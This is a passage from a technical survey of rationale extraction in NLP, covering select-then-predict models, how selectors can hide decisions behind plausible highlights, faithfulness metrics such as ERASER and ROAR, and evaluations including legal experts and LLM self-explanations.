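prediction = predictor(mask × text)

The predictor does not receive the words that the mask leaves out, so changing them while keeping the mask fixed never changes the prediction. This guarantee does not cover the selection step, where every word of the text can influence the mask.

The guarantee holds only if the masking comes before the predictor mixes information between neighboring words, as it does in Dai and Goebel's model. But their predictor adds position information after the masking, so it can still detect where the gaps are. In effect, it receives both the selected words and the mask, which the selector computed from the whole review.

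Some papers overstate the guarantee. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), unselected input makes "no contribution to prediction", and Liu and colleagues repeat the claim. This would be true if the selector never read the words it leaves out, as in the sequential method of Oosterhuis and colleagues. In the ordinary design, the selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can contribute by influencing which other words are picked. Jain and colleagues are more precise. They call the rationales from their method, FRESH, faithful with respect to the final classifier, and add that they do not clearly understand how that classifier uses the words it receives.

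The difference matters when someone wants to show that a model did not use a piece of information. Jain and colleagues mention gender as information a classifier might exploit unnoticed. Suppose a model screens job applications, and a rationale does not include the word "she". The predictor cannot have read the word, but the selector did. The selector might pick out a gap in employment when the text says "she" and a list of qualifications when the same text says "he".

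### A selector that has already classified the text

A rationale is only as understandable as the process that selected it, according to Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. Their main example is a model built in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier and picks the first word of the text if the result is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
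3. Train a second classifier to reproduce the first one's output from the selected words.

For the running review, the rationale would be "lovely" if the first classifier outputs "positive" and "lovely amber" if it outputs "negative". The second classifier only has to count the words, so the model can be as accurate as one that reads the whole review. The exclusion guarantee still holds, because the second classifier receives only the selected words. But the rationale doesn't show why the first classifier chose that label.

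Readers would soon notice that these rationales are odd, so Zheng and colleagues change the second step. The selector now picks the three most positive words if the first classifier outputs "positive" and the three most negative words if it outputs "negative". It measures how positive or negative a word is by comparing the word's vector with those of a fixed list of words. For the running review, the rationale might be "lovely amber colour" for a positive prediction and "thin", "wet" and "cardboard" for a negative one. Each looks like a good reason for its prediction, but the model is as opaque as before. The rationales that Hsia and colleagues built from typical words of the predicted class work in much the same way, and the longer ones passed the EVAL-X test.

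Zheng and colleagues point out that a single network could learn to imitate the first classifier and the selector together. The finished model would look like any other select-then-predict model. Ordinary joint training could also produce such a selector unintentionally, even with a penalty for evidence left in the unselected words.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale is an intermediate product of a black box and deserves no more trust than other such products just because it consists of words. They compare it to the last internal layer of an image classifier, which often places similar pictures close together and so seems to be organized by meaning. Few people would present that layer as an explanation of the classifier's output, because nobody understands the network that produces it.

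Comparing a rationale to an internal layer goes somewhat too far, because the layer depends on the whole input, while a rationale leaves out most of the text and so limits what the predictor can use. People can also read the selected words and judge whether they would justify the rating. But they can't tell from the words whether the selector had already determined the rating for another reason.

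### A verdict based on one word and explained by another

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related failure, the dominant selector, in which the selected words mean what a reader expects but do not determine the prediction. In their invented example, a film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting, and the reviewer is "only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly classifies the review as negative.

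Suppose "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases such as "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector was trained on human highlights. Annotators tend not to mark a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so training penalizes the selector for picking "Iran". The selector can still use the word without being penalized if it classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" and then passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

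If the selector picks "disappointed" only in reviews that mention Iran, the word becomes stronger evidence of a negative verdict, just as "lovely" became stronger evidence of a positive one when the selector picked it only in otherwise favorable reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then flip the prediction, but a reader who sees only "disappointed" has no reason to test that change.

Jacovi and Goldberg judge highlights by whether they help people dispute a decision, debug a model or take its advice. Someone disputing a decision can argue that the model wrongly ignored certain words, or that the selected words call for a different outcome. In the film example, a person who suspects that the model is biased against films about Iran would find no support for the complaint in the rationale. A developer who is debugging wants to know whether the model used the wrong part of the text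 or misinterpreted the right part. Based on the rationale, the developer might conclude that the model misinterpreted "disappointed", collect more examples of that word and leave the real fault in place. People who take advice from a model may trust it more when its highlights match what they expect to matter, as "disappointed" does.

Highlighting more text doesn't solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine two models that classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One selects only the word "nice", and the other selects enough text to summarize the review. The first rationale cannot show whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision, because the selector may have used any part of the review to choose that word. The summary is easier to trust because the predictor seems to weigh the evidence itself, but the design doesn't ensure that it does. A selector could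 reliably summarize neutrally only if it had no access to the classification task, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model in 2021 that met this condition. FRESH does not, because its importance scores come from a classifier trained on the task.

These examples show that the design allows hidden decisions, but not how often training produces them. The evidence from trained models is indirect. It includes the tests in which the mask alone predicted the decision better than guessing.

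### Replacing one word in a sentence

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well people can understand a trained selector. They trained two models on the five-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank: the score-function design of Lei and colleagues, and HardKuma, which softens the choice of words. They then edited the test sentences one word at a time:

1. Hide a noun, verb or adjective.
2. Let BERT propose 30 words for the gap, so that the new sentence reads naturally.
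3. Keep the proposals that WordNet, a database of word meanings, lists as synonyms of the original word, and use the one that BERT ranks highest. If there are none, leave the word alone.

One edit replaced "piece" with "slice" in a phrase about action moviemaking. Five graduate students checked 100 edits and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the original rationale still supported the prediction in all 91. The analysis covers only edits that did not change the model's prediction, so a reader would expect the rationale to stay the same too.

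| | HardKuma | Score function |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Edits that changed the selection | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Edits that changed the selection of two or more words | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of changes that were at words other than the edited one | 70.4% | 21.7% |

Most edits that had any effect changed whether a single word was selected. This is noticeable because selecting a quarter of a 17-word sentence gives only about four words. In HardKuma, the more accurate model, the change was often five or more words away from the edit. The changes occurred in most sentences and in all parts of a sentence, so it is hard to predict them with a rule. They were less common among the words that express most of the sentiment. In the score-function model, adjectives and adverbs made up 43.5% of the selected words but only 23.0% of the changes.

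The experiment has some weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues analyzed one trained copy of each model, although results for these designs can vary widely with the random seed. Some edits broke the grammar, for instance by changing "has" to "have", and such errors could reasonably change which words a selector picks. For HardKuma, they counted any word with a weight above zero as selected, so a move from no weight to partial weight counts as a change. They also did not compare the models with people, who disagree about which words to mark even when the sentence stays the same.

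An unstable selection does not break the exclusion guarantee, since the predictor receives only the selected words both before and after the edit, but it makes the selector harder to understand. Zheng and colleagues showed graduate students with machine learning knowledge ten examples of real selections before and after an edit. In each of 20 questions, the students then had to tell the model's real selections from a mismatched set. They were right in 45 of 80 answers. Guessing would give 40 on average, and 45 or more about one time in six. The study is too small to rule out that the students had learned a little about the selector, but they had not learned much.

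Later work found larger shifts in the rationale under deliberate attack. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for meaningless words that, when inserted into a text, would change the rationale but not the prediction. All five kinds of rationale model they tested were vulnerable, and neither using BERT nor training on human highlights fixed the problem.

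### Predicting first and selecting afterward

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to make the prediction openly before selecting any words. Their design, predict-select-verify, has three steps:

1. A classifier reads the full text and makes the prediction.
2. A selector picks words that support this prediction.
3. The same classifier reads only the selected words. If it makes the same prediction again, the rationale passes.

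If the classifier labels the example review positive, "lovely amber colour" passes as long as the classifier also labels that phrase positive by itself. "Thin head" would probably fail. The selector cannot affect the prediction, because the classifier has already made it.

The method also avoids the loss of accuracy common in select-then-predict models. Jacovi and Goldberg compared published results for these models with those of similar networks that read the full text. On movie reviews, the basic design's gap from a perfect score was 160% larger than the full-text network's. For FRESH, the increase ranged from zero on MultiRC to 90% on the two-class Treebank.

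Many selections can pass the third step, including trivial ones such as "nice". To find informative words, Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. A contrastive highlight explains why the classifier predicted one class instead of another.

Suppose the classifier calls the example review positive, and a reader thinks "thin head" should have made it negative. The reader runs the classifier on "thin head" alone. If the output is positive, the classifier does not treat the phrase as evidence for a low rating, and the reader has grounds to dispute the prediction. If the output is negative, a program searches for the smallest set of extra words that makes the output positive. If adding "lovely" is enough, the classifier counts the thin head against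 the beer, but "lovely" outweighs it.

The search tries every combination, which needs a lot of computation for longer texts. In a 145-word review where the reader has marked two words, it could add any of 143 single words, 10,153 pairs or 477,191 triples.

In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a classifier mislabeled a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, it classified the article correctly. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" made it wrong again. A developer could act on this finding because it identifies the words that led to the mistake.

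Zheng and colleagues object to this approach. They think a selector should first collect all relevant evidence without bias, and a classifier should then weigh it. They also warn that sentences with missing words differ from normal text, so the classifier's outputs on them may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this problem by using BERT, which learned language by filling in hidden words, and adding randomly highlighted texts to its training. This should help, although a fragment like "lovely thin head" may still be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Zheng and colleagues offer no way to build the selector they describe or to check that a selector works this way. They note that no standard method exists for interpreting such selectors.

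Another drawback of predict-select-verify is that the classifier reads the whole text. In the film example, it could call the review negative because of "Iran", and "disappointed" would still pass as the rationale if the classifier also called that word negative on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg say that dominant selectors are impossible in this design, which is true in the sense that the selector no longer influences the prediction. But the reader could be misled in the same way, unless they thought to test "Iran".

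The table compares what the two designs guarantee. It adds exclusion to a list of claims that Jacovi and Goldberg think readers may believe about highlighted words.

| Claim | Select-then-predict | Predict-select-verify |
|---|---|---|
| The unselected words could not reach the classifier directly | yes | no |
| The selected words support the prediction | no | yes |
| The selected words are sufficient for the prediction | for the predictor only | yes |
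| The selector chose the words without regard to the prediction | no | no |
| The selected words include everything that influenced the prediction | no | no |

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that select-then-predict guarantees none of the claims below the first row. This seems too harsh for sufficiency, since the predictor did reach its output from the selected words. But it may have learned to rely on how the selector chooses them, so the same words might not be sufficient for a person or another model.

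### The value of knowing what was excluded

Leaving out words can protect a predictor from misleading text, as Chen, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* They added an irrelevant sentence to each test review, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance. A good selector should leave out such a sentence, so that the predictor never receives it. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of an ordinary BERT classifier and two select-then-predict models that also use BERT. One selects words with Gumbel-softmax, and the other is SPECTRA.

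| Model | Beer, original | Beer, with added sentence | Hotel, original | Hotel, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 93.8 | 59.5 | 99.5 | 79.3 |
| Gumbel-softmax selector | 93.8 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 59.3 |
| SPECTRA | 95.4 | 89.7 | 94.5 | 51.3 |

On the beer reviews, the full-text classifier was less accurate than always choosing the more common class (68.9%), while the select-then-predict models lost less than six points. On the hotel reviews, which the models rated for cleanliness, the select-then-predict models did worse than the full-text classifier and were close to guessing because of what the selector picked. When the added sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", the Gumbel-softmax selector picked that adjective 98.5% of the time. On the beer reviews, it picked the added adjective, "horrible" or "fabulous", only 20.5% of the time. Once the selector picks a misleading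 word, the predictor has little other text to counter it.

On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a text, accuracy depended on what the selector picked. It was 91.1% when the selector picked the real evidence and left out the added sentence, and 73.6% when it picked the added sentence and left out the evidence. Chen and colleagues then inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and taught the selector to skip them. Accuracy with the added sentence rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost the same as on the original texts. Training the selector on human highlights did not have this effect. It made the selector better at finding the real evidence, but also more likely to pick the added sentence.

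Knowing what text the selector excluded is useful even if nobody can explain why, because the predictor had no access to that text. If a prediction is wrong and the decisive sentence is missing from the rationale, a developer can concentrate on the selector. A person disputing a decision can show that the predictor never received a relevant passage.

A word's absence from the rationale does not show that the word made no difference to the outcome. In the film example, the absence of "Iran" shows only that the predictor did not read it. Testing whether the word mattered would require replacing it with "Hawaii", running the selector and predictor again, and comparing both the rationales and the predictions. Even if neither changed, the result would apply only to that sentence and that replacement.

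## Measuring whether a rationale is faithful

Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" tests one word in one sentence. To compare explanation methods across a whole dataset, researchers usually delete the highlighted words from every text, or delete everything else, and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

### The two ERASER scores

The most common versions of this test come from DeYoung and colleagues, who defined two scores for the ERASER benchmark. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted from the full text, then

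comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a classifier gives the running review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the rationale is "lovely amber colour". Without the phrase the probability is 0.35, and with only the phrase it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the words lowered the probability. Sufficiency measures how much the probability drops when only the phrase is kept, so lower is better despite the name. Either score can be negative. If the probability rose to 0.95 without the phrase, comprehensiveness would be −0.05, which would be unexpected for words meant to justify the prediction.

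Many post-hoc methods rank all the tokens but don't specify how many to highlight. For these, DeYoung and colleagues compute each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the results. They also score a random ranking for comparison, because the size of the scores depends on the classifier. The table gives their results for movie reviews. The last column shows how well each ranking puts human-marked words first, where 1 is perfect.

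| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME has the best ERASER scores here, and all three methods beat the random ranking. But on e-SNLI, attention had a sufficiency score of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for a random ranking.

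Deleting words can also miss evidence that the classifier uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that needs only one of two cues. If either "lovely" or "amber" is enough for a positive prediction, deleting "lovely" from a text that contains both leaves the prediction unchanged, so the word appears useless.

Sufficiency is of little use for evaluating a select-then-predict model. The predictor receives only the rationale, so the model's probability for the full review is the predictor's probability for the rationale. If that is 0.80 for "lovely amber colour", the score is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. A lone full stop that signals the rating also scores 0. Giving the predictor the full review would change the score but not make it meaningful, because the predictor was never trained on full reviews. DeYoung and colleagues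 consider these models faithful by construction and report only their agreement with human marks. As the "Iran" example showed, the construction makes the rationale faithful to the predictor's reasons for the label, but not to the selector's reasons for choosing those words.

### Texts with holes

A review with its key phrase cut out looks unlike the training data, so the classifier may lose confidence because the text is damaged, whether or not the missing words were evidence.

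Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet picture with a constant value. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures had therefore survived, and more than four fifths of the original drop came from testing the first classifier on a kind of picture it had not been trained on.

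Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also distrust the scores but reject this reasoning. They argue that for a particular trained classifier, the change in words is clearly what lowered its confidence, because nothing else changed. Asking what would have happened if the classifier had been trained on such texts is, in their view, asking about a different classifier.

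Their own objection is that the scores depend on factors nobody intends to measure. Suppose somebody trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation compares the prediction with the output for the mask token. That token never appeared in the training data, so its output depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings. Two classifiers trained this way could give the same output for every word in the dictionary and still produce different importance scores for "lovely". People expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its data, so they would misread both scores.

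Faithfulness scores also depend on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues deleted the same random tokens in five ways and compared how much accuracy the classifiers lost. Accuracy fell least when they substituted the mask token or blocked the network's attention to the deleted tokens. On two-class Treebank sentences, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy when the tokens' vectors were set to zero than when the mask token replaced them. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same rationales from the same classifier.

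### Retraining on the damaged texts

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to let the classifier get used to the damage. Their procedure, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the features of every training and test example.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, for example 10%, with a constant value in both sets.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the damaged training set, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test set. Do this five times, because training results vary.
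4. Repeat for larger shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen features.

If a method has found the important features, removing them should lower accuracy faster than removing features at random. Hooker and colleagues tested whether the model must be retrained after each removal, using artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until the 12 useless features were gone. On real images, several popular methods did no better than random removal.

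However, the new classifier may use different features from the original, which is the one to be explained. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that relies on one feature when another would serve equally well. If the original classifier uses only "lovely" and the new one reaches the same accuracy with "amber", the test wrongly rejects "lovely". *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts ROAR to text to address this problem. The procedure masks some of the top-ranked tokens, retrains the classifier, ranks the remaining tokens again and masks more, so "amber" can move to the top once "lovely" is gone. This is practical for small recurrent networks and RoBERTa, but difficult for large language models.

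Jethani and colleagues point out that retraining also fails when the selection encodes the label, because the new classifier can learn the code. Deleting the selected tokens, as ROAR does, leaves gaps whose positions can reveal the label. This can happen even when the deleted tokens were genuine evidence, so the test may also reject a good rationale.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further weakness in ROAR. They blurred the importance maps that explanation methods produce for images. Blurring uses no information about the classifier, so it cannot make a map more faithful. Yet in 81 comparisons, one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score 74 times and another 76 times. They attribute this to the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of birds, a newly trained classifier reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only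 28% when one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Their experiments did not include text, but methods that highlight unbroken passages may gain a similar advantage there.

### Training the classifier to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues prefer to change the classifier before explaining it. They train it on every text twice, once whole and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, under the same label. Because the tokens are chosen at random, the choice itself carries no information about the label. Across six datasets, this training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, and it improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

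Training on masked texts also changed the scores. Hase and colleagues wrote a program that searches each text for the words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. On SNLI, the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is built, the best sets of words for an ordinary BERT classifier had an average sufficiency of −1.65 percentage points, so a few words made the classifier slightly more confident than the whole text did. After training on masked texts, the best score was 14.16 points. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness fell from 72.78 to 47.80 points. Hase and colleagues attribute this to a classifier being easier to push toward 0% or 100% confidence with kinds of input it has never seen. Some explanations therefore scored well because the classifier reacted erratically to damaged text.

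*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a related method, masked fine-tuning, which replaces ROAR's many rounds of retraining with a single one. The test masks the highest-ranked tokens in stages, re-ranks the remaining tokens at each stage, and checks that the masked text still resembles the text the model was trained on. A ranking passes the test if the model performs worse than it does when random tokens are masked.

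In both cases, the scores describe the classifier trained on masked texts. Testing a retrained copy of an ordinary classifier doesn't show whether explanations of the deployed original are faithful. The approach works best when the builder plans for it from the start.

### Planting the answer

All these tests lack a known correct answer. Zhou and colleagues supplied one by changing the data so that a good classifier had to use certain words. They took 12,000 beer reviews and gave each a random label, which made the original text useless for prediction. They then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. In a review labelled positive, for example, "an off-white head" became "the off-white head". A classifier that ignored the articles would be right about half the time, so one with over 97% accuracy must be using them.

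The random labels make the test valid. Other researchers had earlier trained a classifier on pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched the animal, and they assumed that it used the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier could do well on the same pictures by using the animal alone, the background alone or both.

An attention model reached over 97% accuracy on the beer reviews, but only 8.6% of its attention weight fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Zhou and colleagues also trained rationale models, using Lei and colleagues' design and HardKuma, to select between 7% and 15% of the words. These models came close to the best possible precision and recall on the articles, except for HardKuma at the lowest selection rate, which tended to pick the first few words of a review. A selector that signaled the label with commas would have failed this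 test, since its rationales would have contained no articles.

In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues added decoys. They split each review in the middle and made the articles in one half match the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, and accuracy stayed above 97%. But the models, especially Lei and colleagues' design, missed some informative articles and selected decoys. A reader would conclude that the decoys influenced the prediction, although Zhou and colleagues assume that the predictor ignores them. The predictor did receive every highlighted word, so the exclusion guarantee held, but the rationale was still misleading.

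A planted cue is a fair test of an explanation only if the model has to use the cue. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes an image classifier trained on pictures with planted objects in the center and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy by using the objects at the edge and ignoring those in the center. An explanation that left out the center would be correct, but it would score poorly on a test that required every planted object. In the beer reviews, one informative article is enough to predict the label, so Zhou and colleagues require only that a rationale contain at least one.

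Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method can detect subtler cues. Swapping "a" and "the" creates a simple signal with a fixed form, whereas a real classifier may respond to tone or to combinations of words. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the test before using an explanation method on the model being studied.

### What overlap with human marks measures

Beer reviews with planted articles have a known right answer because researchers built it in. For natural texts, researchers usually compare the model's selection with words that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues count the tokens that the two selections share. Suppose an annotator marks "lovely amber colour , thin head", and the model selects "lovely amber colour". All three selected tokens are correct, so precision is 1. The annotator marked six tokens, so recall is 0.5, and the F1 score, which combines precision and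 recall, is 0.67. A second measure divides the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens in either selection, and counts a passage as found if the result is above 0.5. Here the result is 3/6, or exactly 0.5, so the passage does not count as found.

Both numbers measure plausibility. Neither takes the classifier's computation into account, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness. Of the three methods in the movie review results above, attention agreed best with human marks and LIME agreed worst, but LIME had the best ERASER scores.

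Ghasemi Madani and Minervini show how far a rationale's faithfulness can diverge from its agreement with human marks. They combined the sufficiency and comprehensiveness results into one faithfulness score, combined the agreement results into another, and scaled both relative to the other models in the comparison.

| Model | Training signal for the rationales | Agreement with people | Faithfulness |
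|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX (Chan and colleagues) | human marks | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| REFER | faithfulness | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| REFER | both | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The last row shows that the two qualities are compatible, at least when training rewards both. But as in Chan and colleagues' experiments, the training optimized the same quantities that the test measured.

Low overlap is also ambiguous. The explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier uses strange evidence. In the second case, the rationale is useful because it exposes the problem.

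### Legal experts and the European Court of Human Rights

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (January 2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal asked lawyers to judge rationales, since reasons in law matter as much as outcomes. They trained a BERT model for legal text to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Because earlier datasets had many mislabeled cases, they built a new one and used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The classifier's F1 score was 0.77.

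They explained its predictions with two post-hoc methods. MaRC searches for a mask that preserves the prediction when the classifier receives only the selected words and damages it when the classifier receives only the rest. ISR tries several existing highlighting methods and lengths on each text and keeps the passage whose removal changes the prediction most. The table gives four automatic scores, with random highlights and two common methods for comparison. The first two columns are rescaled ERASER scores, for which higher is better. For sufficiency, an empty text scores 0. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.80 with the rationale and 0.50 with an empty text, the rationale recovers 0.30 of the 0.40 lost by emptying the text, a score of 0.75.

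| Highlights | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from the rationales alone | F1 without the rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC has the best rescaled scores on both measures, while ISR's sufficiency is barely better than random. Attention's ERASER scores are almost random, but it gives the best F1 from the rationales alone. The methods also selected different amounts of text, which affects all four columns, so Namazov and colleagues ran ROAR as a check. Attention did best on ROAR, and ISR beat MaRC. The automatic tests therefore give different faithfulness rankings for the same classifier and cases.

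For the human evaluation, the researchers chose ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One lawyer, Expert A, who knew the outcomes, read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported the outcome. Expert B then saw only the passages selected by Expert A, MaRC and ISR, and judged whether each of the 30 sets supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient for one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines on 12 pilot decisions.

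ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates and section numbers cut off from their sentences. Expert A chose 91 passages, which were whole paragraphs or long stretches of them, while ISR chose 108 and MaRC chose 168. Length alone does not explain the difference, since MaRC's passages contained more text in total (5,183 tokens against 3,959).

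The study is small, with ten cases and one judge, because legal experts are expensive. Using three language models in place of Expert B did not solve this problem. The best model agreed with the lawyer on sufficiency with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, with a wide confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.71.

Expert B judged whether the rationales were plausible. The classifier may really respond to dates and broken phrases, in which case the rationales are faithful but the classifier is unfit to justify a legal decision. Or the methods may have extracted the wrong words. A lawyer could not use the rationales in either case, and the automatic scores cannot be used to tell which is true because they contradict each other.

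### Texts from another domain

Classifiers are often used on texts from a different source than their training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested how this affects rationales. They used two groups of three datasets, one with film and Yelp reviews and one with Amazon reviews of music, groceries and instruments. They trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the other two in its group, which gives 12 train-test pairs.

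In many cases, the rescaled ERASER scores of post-hoc highlights went up on unfamiliar texts, although the researchers had expected the highlights to become less faithful. The table shows sufficiency for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. Scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, was the best highlighting method in the study.

| Test texts | Classifier's F1 | Random highlights | Scaled attention | Difference |
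|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Treebank | 86.8 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

On the Treebank, scaled attention's raw score rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but the score for random highlights rose more, so scaled attention's advantage over chance halved. On IMDB, its raw score hardly changed, but its advantage grew. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend trusting a highlighting method on new texts only if it beats random highlights.

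For select-then-predict models, the measure was accuracy. HardKuma, built with recurrent networks, did not differ significantly from a full-text network of the same type in 9 of the 12 pairs. FRESH, built with BERT, matched full-text BERT in only 5 of the 12 pairs when it used the better highlighting methods, though it was more accurate than HardKuma in 11 of the 12. With only five runs per model, a gap of a few points could go undetected, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that two models are equally accurate.

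The share of words a selector picked also depended on its training data. HardKuma selected 56.8% of the words in Treebank sentences after training on the Treebank, but 14.1% after training on Yelp. A highlighting method's ERASER scores rarely predicted how accurate FRESH would be with that method. Only four of the 36 correlations that Chrysostomou and Aletras computed were statistically significant, so neither measure can replace the other.

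### An order for testing

No single score is decisive, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends using deletion tests as specific diagnostics alongside other evidence. The quick checks for encoding should come first, because a selector that signals the label through its choice of words can distort most of the later results.

1. Try to predict the model's decision from the mask alone, and score the rationales with an evaluator such as EVAL-X. A strong signal is a warning of encoding. A weak one does not rule out a code that uses meaningful words.
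2. Plant a decisive word in a copy of the data and retrain. If the rationales miss the word, the method cannot be trusted with harder cues. If they find it, subtler cues may still escape.
3. Compute comprehensiveness and, for classifiers that read the full text, sufficiency. Compare both with random highlights of the same length. This can expose highlights that are no better than chance, but a good score may still come from the damage to the text.
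4. Repeat the third test on a classifier trained on randomly masked texts. This largely removes the damage as an explanation, but the result applies to the new classifier. ROAR is an alternative only if the selection contains no code.
5. Replace words outside the rationale and run the whole model again. A changed prediction proves that an unselected word mattered. An unchanged one covers only that replacement.
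6. Repeat the deletion tests and the accuracy comparison on texts from another source. This can reveal that good results depended on the original data, but not why.
7. Compare the rationales with human marks. The overlap can show that readers will find them unconvincing. However high it is, it cannot rule out that the model decided for other reasons.

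## Asking a language model for its rationale

The simplest way to get a rationale today takes two prompts and no training. A user gives a language model the example review, asks whether the writer liked the beer's appearance, and then asks it to quote the words that decided the answer. The model might output "positive" and then "lovely amber colour". Researchers call the quotation a self-explanation. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, also tried asking for the explanation before the label.

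Whether the model gives the label or the quotation first, the whole review is in the prompt when it outputs the label, so the label need not depend on the quoted words. The phrase "wet cardboard" can change the label without being quoted, whereas the predictor in a select-then-predict model never receives the phrase if the selector leaves it out. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, adds that a language model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the label, without access to information about that process.

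A user could restore the guarantee that unquoted words don't affect the prediction by opening a new session and asking the model to classify only the quoted words, much as FRESH does with a second classifier. But the model would have read the whole review before choosing those words, so its choice could still encode the label.

### What the prompt can set

The prompt can ask for a specific number of words, an output format and exact quotation, but the model may not comply. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets with evidence marked by people. They counted a response as a failure if it contained no passage that matched the text exactly.

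Failure rates were at most 4.3% on MultiRC, SciFact (scientific claims checked against abstracts) and WikiAttack (personal attacks in Wikipedia comments). On the long clinical articles of Evidence Inference, GPT-4 failed 40.3% of the time and Gemini 25.0%. The test is lenient, since a response with one exact quotation and several invented ones would pass. These models are now old, and newer ones may quote more reliably.

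The length of the rationale is harder to control. Liu and colleagues set no limit for the language model they tested, because such models count badly. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked for exactly as many words as annotators had marked. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the annotators on FEVER from an F1 of 29.5 to 43.2. However, some models returned the wrong number of words or words that were not in the text.

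Whether the model gave its label or its quotation first made little difference to accuracy in Elbakian and Carton's tests. GPT-4 was 4 to 5 points less accurate on four of the five datasets when it had to quote first. Gemini's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

### Quoted words against gradients

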